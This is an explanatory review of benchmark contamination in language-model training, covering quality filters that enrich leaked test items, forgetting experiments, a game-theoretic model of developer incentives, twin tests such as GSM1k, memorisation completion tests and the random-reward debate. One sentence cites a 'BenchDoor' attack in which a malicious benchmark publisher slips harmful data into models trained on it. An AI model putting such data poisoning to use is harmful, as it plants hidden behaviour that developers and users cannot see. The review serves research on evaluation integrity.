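Developers usually score web documents with a classifier, a small model that estimates each document's quality, and train on the best. Godey and colleagues suspected that this filtering had helped bring test questions into OLMo-2's training data. They added 35 benchmark items with their solutions to 99,965 web documents: 15 from MMLU, 10 from the school mathematics test GSM8K and 10 from the graduate-level science test GPQA. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers.

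The DCLM classifier, which the developers of OLMo-2 used, placed every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. A filter changes the share of leaked items in the data by the factor

enrichment = (fraction of leaked items kept) / (fraction of all documents kept)

If a developer keeps the top 5% of documents and every leaked item passes the filter, leaked items become 20 times as common (1/0.05). In the experiment, the 25 MMLU and GSM8K items made up one in every 4,000 documents before filtering. Afterwards they would be 25 among 5,000, or one in 200. A model trained on a fixed amount of text would then be trained on each leaked question about 20 times as often as without the filter. If the filter kept the top 20% instead, the increase would be at most fivefold.

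The bias comes from the examples of good text used to train the classifier. DCLM's designers trained it to separate ordinary web pages from machine-written instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The instructions and posts tend to pose a short question and answer it directly, as benchmark items do. The classifier for FineWeb-Edu, another widely used collection, scores text for educational value and also ranked the MMLU and GSM8K items highly. Inria's classifier scores general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar, and did not noticeably favour those items.

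The experiment is small and somewhat artificial, with only 35 items, each presented as a separate document. A real leak may sit in the middle of a long forum page that the classifier ranks lower. The experiment also does not prove that the filter caused the rise from 1% to 24%, since the two OLMo models differ in other data choices. But it shows how a developer could unintentionally raise contamination many times over by choosing a standard filter.

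### How much a model forgets

A leaked question affects the score only if the model retains something from it. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured this by training models from scratch and inserting questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data a known number of times. They kept another 10,000 questions out of training for comparison. Each model in the table was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount the "Chinchilla" rule recommends for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

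| Parameters | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 32 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, four exposures raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by about 16 each. After 144 exposures, every model answered nearly everything correctly. The 8B Garlic model was trained on its benchmark data even more times but scored only 65% on MMLU. The shuffled answers are one likely reason, and another is that Bordt and colleagues tested their models on the exact text they had inserted.

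Training on more fresh text weakened the effect. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 exposures raised the score by 18 points when the model was trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text. At 15 times that amount, the difference was within the margin of error. In a further test, the team inserted all the leaked questions between the first and second Chinchilla amounts. After another five Chinchilla amounts, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. When the team instead repeated the same 100 million tokens of ordinary text, the forgetting levelled off before it was complete, so the fresh text mattered, not just the additional training.

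*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and confirmed that models forget, but found that seeing questions 144 times still had a statistically significant effect after further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. It is therefore less certain that models forget heavily repeated questions completely than that they forget them substantially.

To try a larger model, Bordt and colleagues exposed a partly trained OLMo-7B to four benchmarks four times each, which raised its average score by 17 points. They then continued normal training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. The 1B version followed almost the same curve after about one-sixth as much text, which matches the difference in size, so a larger model seems to need proportionally more fresh text to forget.

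Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. By step t₂, the direct contribution of an update made at step t₁ has shrunk to the fraction

w = (1 − γ_(t₁+1) λ) × (1 − γ_(t₁+2) λ) × … × (1 − γ_(t₂) λ)

Here γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes only 0.003% of the contribution, but after 100,000 steps just 5% is left. Models in the experiments forgot faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues treat the formula as a cautious estimate. By this measure, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The Llama figure is only mildly reassuring, because the model may still retain material from the other 90%.

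Meta's own analysis of Llama 3, cited by Bordt and colleagues, suggests a larger effect. Meta estimated that contamination may have added up to 14 points on HellaSwag and up to 8 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. If Meta compared scores on questions found in the training data with scores on the rest, the estimate could have the same weakness as the MMLU comparison, because the questions found may be easier.

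### Dose, size and timing

These results leave a puzzle, since a few exposures can add 16 points in one training run and nothing in another. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, explain the difference by two factors. One is capacity, the number of parameters available to store the test. The other is what they call incentive, meaning how much the model's overall training error falls if it memorises the test. The incentive depends on the dose, which is the share of test data in everything the model reads:

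dose = (copies of the test × tokens in the test) / total training tokens

The test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, has about 1.4 million tokens, for example. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 344 million parameters is trained on 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the test set are a dose of 2%. If the developer trains on 16 times as much text with the same number of copies, the dose falls to 0.13%, and memorising the test set reduces the overall error much less. On this account, the "negligible" results come from low doses and the "potent" ones from high doses, and larger models respond more strongly to the same dose.

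Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of dilution directly in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models solved hardly any problems with ten copies or fewer, but their scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. This is a much higher threshold than in the multiple-choice experiments, where four exposures made a clear difference. Weak memorisation may be enough to choose among a few short answers, but to write out a memorised solution, a model must reproduce a long text from start to finish.

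Scores also fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Making the models choose their words more randomly cut scores by a factor of up to 40, and the drop was largest for long solutions. Here, a new version of the test would have exposed the contamination immediately, unlike CareQA in the Garlic experiment. The models' ability probably explains much of the difference. Models this small cannot do competition mathematics at all, so they could only recite memorized answers, while an 8B model can learn something from exam questions that it can use elsewhere.

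A small amount of contamination can affect a model without raising its score. With a single copy of MATH in their training data, most of the models predicted the text of the reference solutions better than clean models trained with unlimited computing power would, according to a curve fitted to the clean models' results. But the models with one copy solved no more problems than the clean ones.

The share of benchmark data in a whole training run can understate its effect if that data comes late. Benchmark data made up half of the 8B Garlic model's last 100 billion tokens, but only 1.25% of the four trillion tokens it was trained on. All of it came at the end, with no new text afterwards to make the model forget it. Bordt and colleagues, however, found the largest gains on questions repeated evenly throughout training, larger even than on questions concentrated near the end.

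For a large model with a long training run, a test question that appears once in web text early in training is therefore probably harmless. The risk is greater for questions that pass a quality filter, because filtering makes them a larger share of the training data and developers often save their most selective mixes for mid-training. The risk is greater still in post-training, where the ZebraLogic puzzles entered Olmo 3's data, because the model trains on comparatively little data between then and its release.

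## The contamination game: when including test items pays

The Inria team decided not to remove test questions from Gaperon's ordinary training data. Godey and colleagues knew they would be comparing their models with closed-data ones, and with open ones whose developers had not decontaminated extensively, so they could not see how cleaning their own data would serve their interests as a research team. They think it matters less whether developers contaminate their data on purpose than whether the field's way of valuing models rewards them for it.

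They develop this idea in an appendix, as a game in which each developer chooses how much benchmark data to train on. The only way to get ahead in this game is to contaminate, whereas in Raman and colleagues' game it was to build better models. The appendix is about a page long and doesn't fit the game to any data. It is useful because it separates what a developer gains by contaminating from what it loses, so one can work out what would have to change for clean data to become the better choice.

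### One developer's payoff

Each developer i chooses a contamination level c_i between 0 and 1, where 1 means training on nothing but benchmark data. It need not add test sets by hand to raise this level. Choosing a filter that favours exam-like web pages has the same effect, and so does skipping the search for leaked questions. The developer's payoff is

u_i = m(c_i − c̄) − αc_i − βp(c_i) − γ·1{c_i > 0}

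where c̄ is the average contamination level of the other developers.

The first term is the competitive gain, which depends on the difference between the developer's contamination and its rivals'. The parameter m sets how much a given difference is worth. If all developers contaminate equally, the term is zero for each of them. If they don't, the gains and losses still add up to zero across all developers, because a developer can rise in rank only if another falls.

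The other terms lower the developer's payoff. The term αc_i represents damage to the model's general abilities, such as the Garlic models' weaker storytelling, and grows in proportion to the contamination. A developer whose contamination is detected loses β. The probability of detection, p(c_i), rises from 0 for clean data to 1 for a model trained only on benchmark data. The last term subtracts a fixed amount γ for any contamination, because 1{c_i > 0} equals one if the developer contaminates and zero if it does not.

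### When contamination pays

To decide, a developer compares its payoff at some level c with its payoff at zero. The difference is

(m − α)c − βp(c) − γ

The rivals' average lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so a developer's best choice does not depend on what the others do.

If m is no greater than α, contamination costs at least as much in quality as it gains in rank, even if nobody ever detects it. Every developer then abstains, and this is the only Nash equilibrium. If m is greater than α, a little contamination may pay, and the developer raises it until the added risk of detection cancels the added gain:

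βp′(c*) = m − α

Here p′(c*) is the rate at which the chance of detection rises at the level c*. The total gain at that level must also cover the fixed cost, so (m − α)c* − βp(c*) must be at least γ. If both conditions hold, all developers contaminate at c*. But the appendix requires only that the chance of detection rises with contamination. It must also rise at an increasing rate, at least around c*, or the first condition could give the worst level instead of the best.

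Godey and colleagues think the second case is more realistic. They argue that the field probably values an edge on well-known benchmarks more than the perceived quality of a model's writing, and that no known method can identify a mildly contaminated model with high confidence. The claim about detection is easier to support than the claim about value, because nobody has measured m.

### A worked example

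As an example with invented numbers, let m = 1, α = 0.4, β = 2 and γ = 0.02, and let the chance of detection be p(c) = c². Each unit of contamination then brings a gain of 0.6 after the loss of quality, while the expected penalty grows at the rate 4c. The two are equal at c* = 0.15, where the chance of detection is 2.25%.

A developer that contaminates alone gains 0.15 in competitive advantage. It loses 0.06 in quality, 0.045 in expected penalties and 0.02 in fixed cost, for a net gain of 0.025. The table gives its payoff in all four situations.

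| The developer's choice | All rivals abstain | All rivals contaminate at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −0.15 |
| Contaminate at 0.15 | +0.025 | −0.125 |

Contaminating is better by 0.025 in either column, so every developer does it, and each ends up with −0.125 instead of the 0 it would get if none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each participant does best by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody defected. The same result holds for any numbers in this game under which contaminating benefits a developer, because the competitive gains cancel out once everyone contaminates and only the losses remain. A lone contaminator gains only 0.025 but lowers its rivals' combined payoff by 0.15.

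With this detection curve, the best level of contamination is (m − α)/2β, which yields a gain of (m − α)²/4β before the fixed cost. A higher penalty therefore reduces contamination gradually at first. At β = 4.5, the best level has fallen to 0.067 and the gain just covers the fixed cost. Above 4.5, abstaining is better, so contamination drops to zero.

Making contamination less valuable deters developers with a smaller change than raising the penalty does, because the gain depends on the square of m − α. The penalty has to more than double before developers abstain, but lowering m from 1 to just below 0.8 is enough. This supports one of Godey and colleagues' recommendations, to design tests on which contamination gives a smaller edge or does more damage to the model.

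They also recommend better detection, and the example shows that the ability to catch mild cases matters most. If the chance of detection were c instead of c², a fully contaminated model would be no easier to catch, but the chance of catching a model with a contamination level of 0.15 would rise from 2.25% to 15%. A penalty of 0.6, less than a seventh of what the original curve requires, would then deter all contamination.

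The penalty probably also depends on whether the contamination looks deliberate. A developer that can plausibly claim an accident may be penalized less than one whose staff evidently copied a test set into the training data, though the game uses the same β for both. If claiming carelessness halves the penalty in the example, from 2 to 1, the developer's best level of contamination doubles to 0.3. A developer that wants to benefit from leaked questions would then do better to neglect its filters than to add the questions itself.

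### Clean data as the expensive option

The fixed cost γ assumes, questionably, that data start out clean and a developer has to do something to contaminate them. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, Heiner (2026) says that laboratories take in so much data that keeping public test questions out of a model requires active effort. Heiner speaks for Surge, which builds benchmarks with paid experts and so benefits from distrust of public ones, but the Inria team's experience supports him on this point, since the team would have had to make an effort to decontaminate its data and none to leave them alone.

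Without the fixed cost (γ = 0), no penalty is high enough to make developers abstain completely. A penalty of 100 only reduces the best level of contamination to 0.003, because a little contamination brings an immediate gain but hardly raises the chance of detection. If searching for leaked questions also costs money, abstaining becomes even less attractive. Public exposure of the worst offenders would therefore do little about low-level neglect. A requirement to run and report a decontamination check might do more, because it would penalize the neglect itself.

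### From a higher score to a higher rank

Godey and colleagues concede that their formula assumes a linear gain, whereas in their own experiment each further increase in test data raised scores by less. If the first leaked questions bring most of the benefit, mild contamination is more attractive than under the formula, and it is also the hardest to detect. Heavy contamination is less attractive, particularly since the Garlic models became unreliable when the share of test data was very high.

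How the gain changes with the amount of contamination also differs between tests and between developers. On tests that require long written solutions, a few leaked copies may add nothing to the score, so mild contamination would have drawbacks and no benefit. The effect of a leak depends on the model's size and the amount of test data leaked, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, so a single value of m cannot be right for all developers.

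Developers also compete for rank, which changes only when one model overtakes another. If contamination raises a model's score by two points but the model overtakes no other, its developer bears the drawbacks of contamination for no visible benefit. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculate how much contamination a model needs to reach first place on benchmarks made up of many tasks. For each model on a leaderboard, they count the fewest tasks its developer would have to train on to put it at the top. They assume that this training raises the model's score on the chosen tasks as far as needed and leaves its other scores unchanged.

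The number of tasks a model must train on to reach the top of a leaderboard depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines task results. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needs to train on 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages scores, and 22 if it averages win rates (the share of rivals a model beats on each task). On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the figures are 16 and 44.5. With averaged scores, a perfect result on a leaked task can make up for several poor results elsewhere. Win rates ignore the size of the margin, so a model must do well on nearly every task to reach the top.

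These counts are approximate, because the two assumptions bias them in opposite directions. The Garlic models did not score perfectly on the tests they had trained on, which suggests a real developer would need more tasks. They also improved on a medical test outside the leaked collection, which suggests it might need fewer. The comparison between the scoring rules is more informative than the exact numbers. A rule that forces a cheating developer to train on more tasks raises its costs and, as Gordienko and colleagues note, its risk of detection, without a larger penalty.

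They also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to contaminate is NP-hard under win-rate scoring, so no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, since 24 tasks have fewer than 17 million combinations and a computer can try them all. The benchmark's designer chooses the scoring rule but has no role in the Inria game. In the game described by Chen and colleagues (2026), the designer moves first.

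### When rivals' behaviour matters

The game omits the influence of rivals, which is odd given why the Inria team wrote it. The team left its data alone because of what its rivals had done, but in the game a developer has the same reason to contaminate its data whether or not its competitors do.

Rivals' choices should matter most obviously through the penalty, since exposure is much less embarrassing for a developer when everyone else's model is contaminated too. Suppose the penalty in the example is 5 when all rivals are clean and 2 when they all contaminate at 0.15. A developer with clean rivals then abstains, because its best payoff from contaminating is −0.002. A developer with contaminated rivals contaminates, as before. Universal abstention and universal contamination are now both equilibria, and developers could keep contaminating simply because each expects the others to do so.

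This version is a coordination problem. A joint commitment or a single round of audits could move every developer to clean data, and afterwards none would gain by contaminating again, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma developers go back to contaminating as soon as enforcement stops. The Inria team's explanation fits the coordination problem better, because the team might have cleaned its data if its competitors had cleaned theirs. But this is one academic team's account, and a company with more to gain from a high rank might contaminate whether or not its competitors did.

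### Repeated releases

The Inria game is played once, but developers release new models repeatedly. Repetition can make cooperation possible, because developers can punish cheating later. For example, they could all abstain until someone exposes a contaminated model, then all contaminate permanently. In the original example, a developer that cheats gains at most 0.025 now and loses 0.125 in every later round. If exposure were immediate and certain, developers would abstain as long as each valued the next round at least one-sixth as much as the present one.

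With the original detection curve, the threat is much weaker. A developer can contaminate so lightly that exposure is unlikely, and developers will avoid contamination only if they value the next round at about 95% or more of the present one. A laboratory that has to raise money on the strength of its next release may not be that patient. False accusations would make cooperation even harder to sustain, since a single one would end it.

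*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a repeated contest in more detail. Over 40 monthly rounds, six developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, while customers, funders, a regulator and the media respond. Published scores influence which model customers adopt, but customers' satisfaction depends on what the model can do. Disappointed customers may switch, so a developer with inflated scores can lose them. But funders give more money to developers with high scores, which helps those developers stay ahead.

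The developers in this simulation learn from their results which abilities the benchmarks reward and shift their spending accordingly. They do not train on leaked questions, so this is closer to training on the test task. Hiding the test questions and their weighting narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues built many of these mechanisms in by hand and offer the results as hypotheses for others to test. The simulation is therefore better evidence that money and customers could push developers in opposite directions than of which has more influence.

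Repetition also gives developers time to learn what an evaluator tests. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study an evaluator that draws tasks at random and keeps the selection secret until it publishes the scores. A developer that cannot predict the tasks does best by improving its model broadly. With each round, however, it sees more of them and can specialise. If the evaluator reveals k tasks per round and there are F possible tasks, the upper limit on the resulting harm after t rounds, as a share of its maximum, is

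kt / (kt + F)

With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed per round, the limit is about 5% after one round and 50% after 20. Revealing fewer tasks slows the learning but makes the scores noisier. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task, because fresh draws from the same pool eventually reveal its contents.

### Costs outside the formula

In the Inria formula, the disadvantages of contamination all fall on the developer that contaminates, apart from the rank its rivals lose. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) describe a harm to everyone who relies on the scores. They treat a score as the model's true quality plus a systematic bias and random noise. The variance of the noise is σ²/B², where σ² is a constant and B is the benchmark's validity. Each question adds to B according to how well it separates the best models, and contamination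 reduces its contribution. If half of a set of equally useful questions leaks completely, B is halved and the variance quadruples. The quadrupling results from their choice of formula. Under ordinary sampling theory, halving the number of useful questions would only double the variance. Either way, an honest developer with a better model finds it harder to prove that its model is better.

Someone also has to replace the contaminated questions. Heiner estimates the cost of a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 programming tasks, each taking an engineer 60 hours to write. At $250 an hour, the benchmark would cost $15 million to build, and replacing a third of the tasks each year would cost another $5 million a year. A developer that contaminates someone else's benchmark pays none of this, so the total harm in the worked example exceeds the developers' combined losses.

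Training on test items can also harm the developer. One risk is to security, because benchmark data often come from strangers. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that a malicious publisher could exploit developers' wish for higher scores to get harmful data into models trained on its benchmark.

A more immediate harm is that the developer loses its own measure of progress. Developers use test scores to make decisions, such as choosing between two mixes of training data. If test questions have leaked into one mix, a higher score for that mix no longer shows that it produces a better model, and the developer may spend a large computing budget on the wrong one. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to keep some tests out of their training data. Truong and colleagues observe that developers often have private benchmarks that outside evaluators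 never see.

Private tests discourage contamination less than they seem to, however, because they give the developer no reason to protect the public ones. A company with good internal tests can let public benchmarks leak into its training data and still know how good its models are. A small team that cannot afford its own tests has more to lose from contamination, because it relies on public benchmarks for both guidance and publicity.

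A high public score is also worth more to some developers than to others. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that China's leading open models are slightly more focused on benchmarks than the leading closed laboratories in the United States. He argues that their developers want to always appear close behind the best closed models. In the game, this would mean a higher m. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, a developer with m = 1 contaminates and one with m = 0.75 does not. But Lambert is writing about benchmark focus and does not accuse these developers of training on test questions. He also calls it naive to attribute their results to overfitting, because the models are "genuinely strong".

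## GSM8K and MATH-500: checking scores against fresh problems

Outsiders can check for contamination without access to the training data by comparing a model's score on a public benchmark with its score on new questions. In a fresh twin test, researchers build a new test that matches an old one in content and difficulty, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. If the two tests match well, a lower score on the new one suggests contamination or overfitting, which means the model was fitted too closely to the old test.

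### A twin for GSM8K

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The TensorFlow dataset catalogue lists 1,319 of them as the test set. By mid-2024 the best models were solving over 95%. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a matching set of 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, at the data company Scale AI, and describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. In one problem, a street guitarist breaks three strings a week at $3 each, and the task is to work out what he spends on strings in a year.

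Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that took that many. Another person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. After a further audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with big numbers.

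To check the match, the team asked 19 people who had not written any problems to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five. They were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K. GSM1k was therefore not obviously harder, although the group was too small to reveal a difference of a few percent. A check with models too old to have seen GSM8K was even less informative, because GPT-2 solved under 1% of either set.

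### Which models dropped

In the main test, every prompt began with five solved problems from GSM8K's training set. The team repeated the test with eight solved problems from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format. The table shows selected results, in percent and percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
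| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models scored lower on the new problems than on the old ones at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and Mistral's largest, did about equally well on both sets.

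Some difference between two tests is always due to luck in the choice of questions. If a model solves a share p₁ of n₁ old questions and p₂ of n₂ new ones, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For Yi-6B-Chat, the standard error of the difference is √(0.437 × 0.563/1319 + 0.357 × 0.643/1205), or 1.94 percentage points. Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, here 3.8 points, only 5% of the time. Yi's drop of 8.0 points is well above that threshold. Mistral-7B's drop of 2.7 points is only 1.4 standard errors, too small on its own to rule out chance. For a model that solves about 90% of both sets, the threshold falls to 2.3 points.

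The team tested 63 models, so one or two should have passed the threshold in each direction by chance. In the main test, 17 models dropped by more than the threshold and two gained by more. With the second prompt, 12 dropped and one gained. Only five models dropped by that much with both prompts: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd, Cohere's Command, Phi-1.5 and Xwin-Math-13B. The results therefore support a general pattern more strongly than a conclusion about any one model.

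Answer formats explain some of the instability. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 19% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76% with the second. It did three points better on the new problems than on GSM8K with the first prompt, but six points worse with the second. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, where people, not a program, read the answers, lists Claude 3 Opus at 95.2% on GSM1k, 13 points higher than in the table. Such errors mostly cancel out in a twin test because they affect both scores, but they may not do so completely.

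Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the strongest models score about as well on new problems as on old ones. Their developers may have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. The team prefers the second explanation, since Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model only. If that is right, the test cannot show that a strong model is free of contamination. But a leak can add at most seven points to the score of a model that solves 93% of new problems, so the score is still a fair guide for customers to what the model can do.

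A model whose score drops on new problems has not necessarily just memorised answers. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

### What a drop can reveal about its cause

If leaked questions caused the drops, the models that dropped most should also find the text of GSM8K most familiar. The team measured familiarity by the probability that a model assigns to the test questions, averaged per character:

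(1/c) Σ log p(x_i | x_<i)

Here c is the number of characters, and each term is the log-probability of the next token x_i given the text before it. The rank correlation between this measure and the size of the drop was 0.36. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a squared correlation, but the analysis reports it as the correlation itself. If the analysis is right, the measure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rank.

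The Llemma models and Math-Shepherd were exceptions. The text was very familiar to the Llemma models, but their scores hardly dropped. Their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the public training data. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by seven points, although the text was relatively unfamiliar to it. The team suspects the model that graded its reasoning during training passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. A developer can also cause a drop by training on the test task or by choosing between versions of a model based on their GSM8K scores. A twin test cannot distinguish these practices from a leak or show whether anyone intended the result.

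### Finishing a half-told problem

Another check, which needs no new benchmark, is to give a model the first part of a public question and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tried this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). One item in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only this opening, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word ("it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?") and gave the correct answer, 7, whereas Llama wrote a different question.

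The table gives the percentage of questions each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60% of their text. AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

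Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before the last two tests existed. The contrast between old and new tests is more convincing than the contrast with Llama, because a model that was just good at predicting how problems end should also have completed some of the new ones. Models can complete some problems this way when little text is missing. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, all three models completed at least 10% of the problems. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of MATH-500 problems from only the first 40% of the text.

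Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same model answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 72.2% when it saw the full text. This is weaker evidence of contamination, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 15% correctly from the same fragments, and a model that has recalled a question can then solve it by working it out. Wu and colleagues attribute the leak to bulk collection of web text, including code repositories that store benchmark problems with their solutions, and do not accuse Alibaba of adding the test on purpose. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and test problems are so similar.

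A low completion rate doesn't rule out contamination. The base version of Qwen3-14B, a later model, completed 43.6% of MATH-500 from 60% of the text, but the post-trained version completed only 7.4%. Post-training seems to have suppressed the recitation but is unlikely to have removed everything the base model had learned. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers deliberately contaminated small Qwen2.5 models and compared them with clean copies. The contaminated models' advantage on GSM8K shrank as training continued, then grew again after post-training, to more than two points in most cases.

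In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* introduced a stricter version of the test, in which the prompt contains no part of the question the model must recall. The researchers gave base models five solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered it. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set this way. Base models from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%, and none of the four reproduced any of MATH-500. On other benchmarks, the ERNIE model wrote out successive items in the order of the test file, which suggests that the file itself was in its training data.

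If every problem the ERNIE model reproduced is counted as wrong, its GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. That is a lower limit, since the model could probably have solved many of these problems anyway. A new set of matching problems would give a better estimate of its ability.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

The leak of MATH-500 matters beyond Qwen's own scores because many researchers test new training methods on Qwen models. In one common method of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the others, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In 2025, some papers reported large gains even when the rewards were wrong or random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, gives the most striking example, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500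 by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

If the effect were general, developers could improve a model's reasoning without knowing any correct answers. Wu and colleagues suspected that the random rewards only helped Qwen to retrieve answers it had memorised. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps from random numbers, which could not have leaked. Because the answers often had many decimals, they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one:

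r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one, and the program adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. For example, an answer of 101 instead of 100 gets a reward of 0.495. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced at best small, unstable gains, which faded when the problems grew from five steps to ten. When the team rewarded wrong answers and penalised correct ones, performance collapsed.

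The experiment shows that random rewards do not teach long arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about MATH-500, because long sums differ from competition problems in much more than freshness. A habit that helps with competition problems might be useless for sums. The AIME 2025 contest is a closer comparison, and according to the review, the gains from random rewards largely vanished there too.

One rival explanation is that random rewards strengthen Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. Both explanations rely on clipping, which limits how far a training update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping only limits how far it can fall. Even with random rewards, training then favours whatever the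 model was already confident about, which could be a memorised answer, as Wu and colleagues believe, or a useful habit such as reasoning in code.

They found that Qwen's answers before and after random-reward training overlapped much more on MATH-500 (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on the arithmetic problems (0.25). This supports the explanation that Qwen had memorized MATH-500 problems, although answers to long sums might vary more regardless of memorization.

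Formatting may account for much of the gain from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Alibaba's official chat format and 72.2% without it, a difference about as large as the reported gain. Wu and colleagues accept that training largely taught the model to cope with the format, and see the score it then reached as a sign of recall. On this view, contamination helps explain the high score, but changing the prompt would have produced most of the improvement.

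Other researchers doubt that clipping supplies a useful signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* also cites gains on models outside the Qwen family, which a leak specific to Qwen cannot explain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the same held for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The effect of random rewards thus depends on the starting model and the behaviour the prompt elicits from it, even when training includes no real problems.

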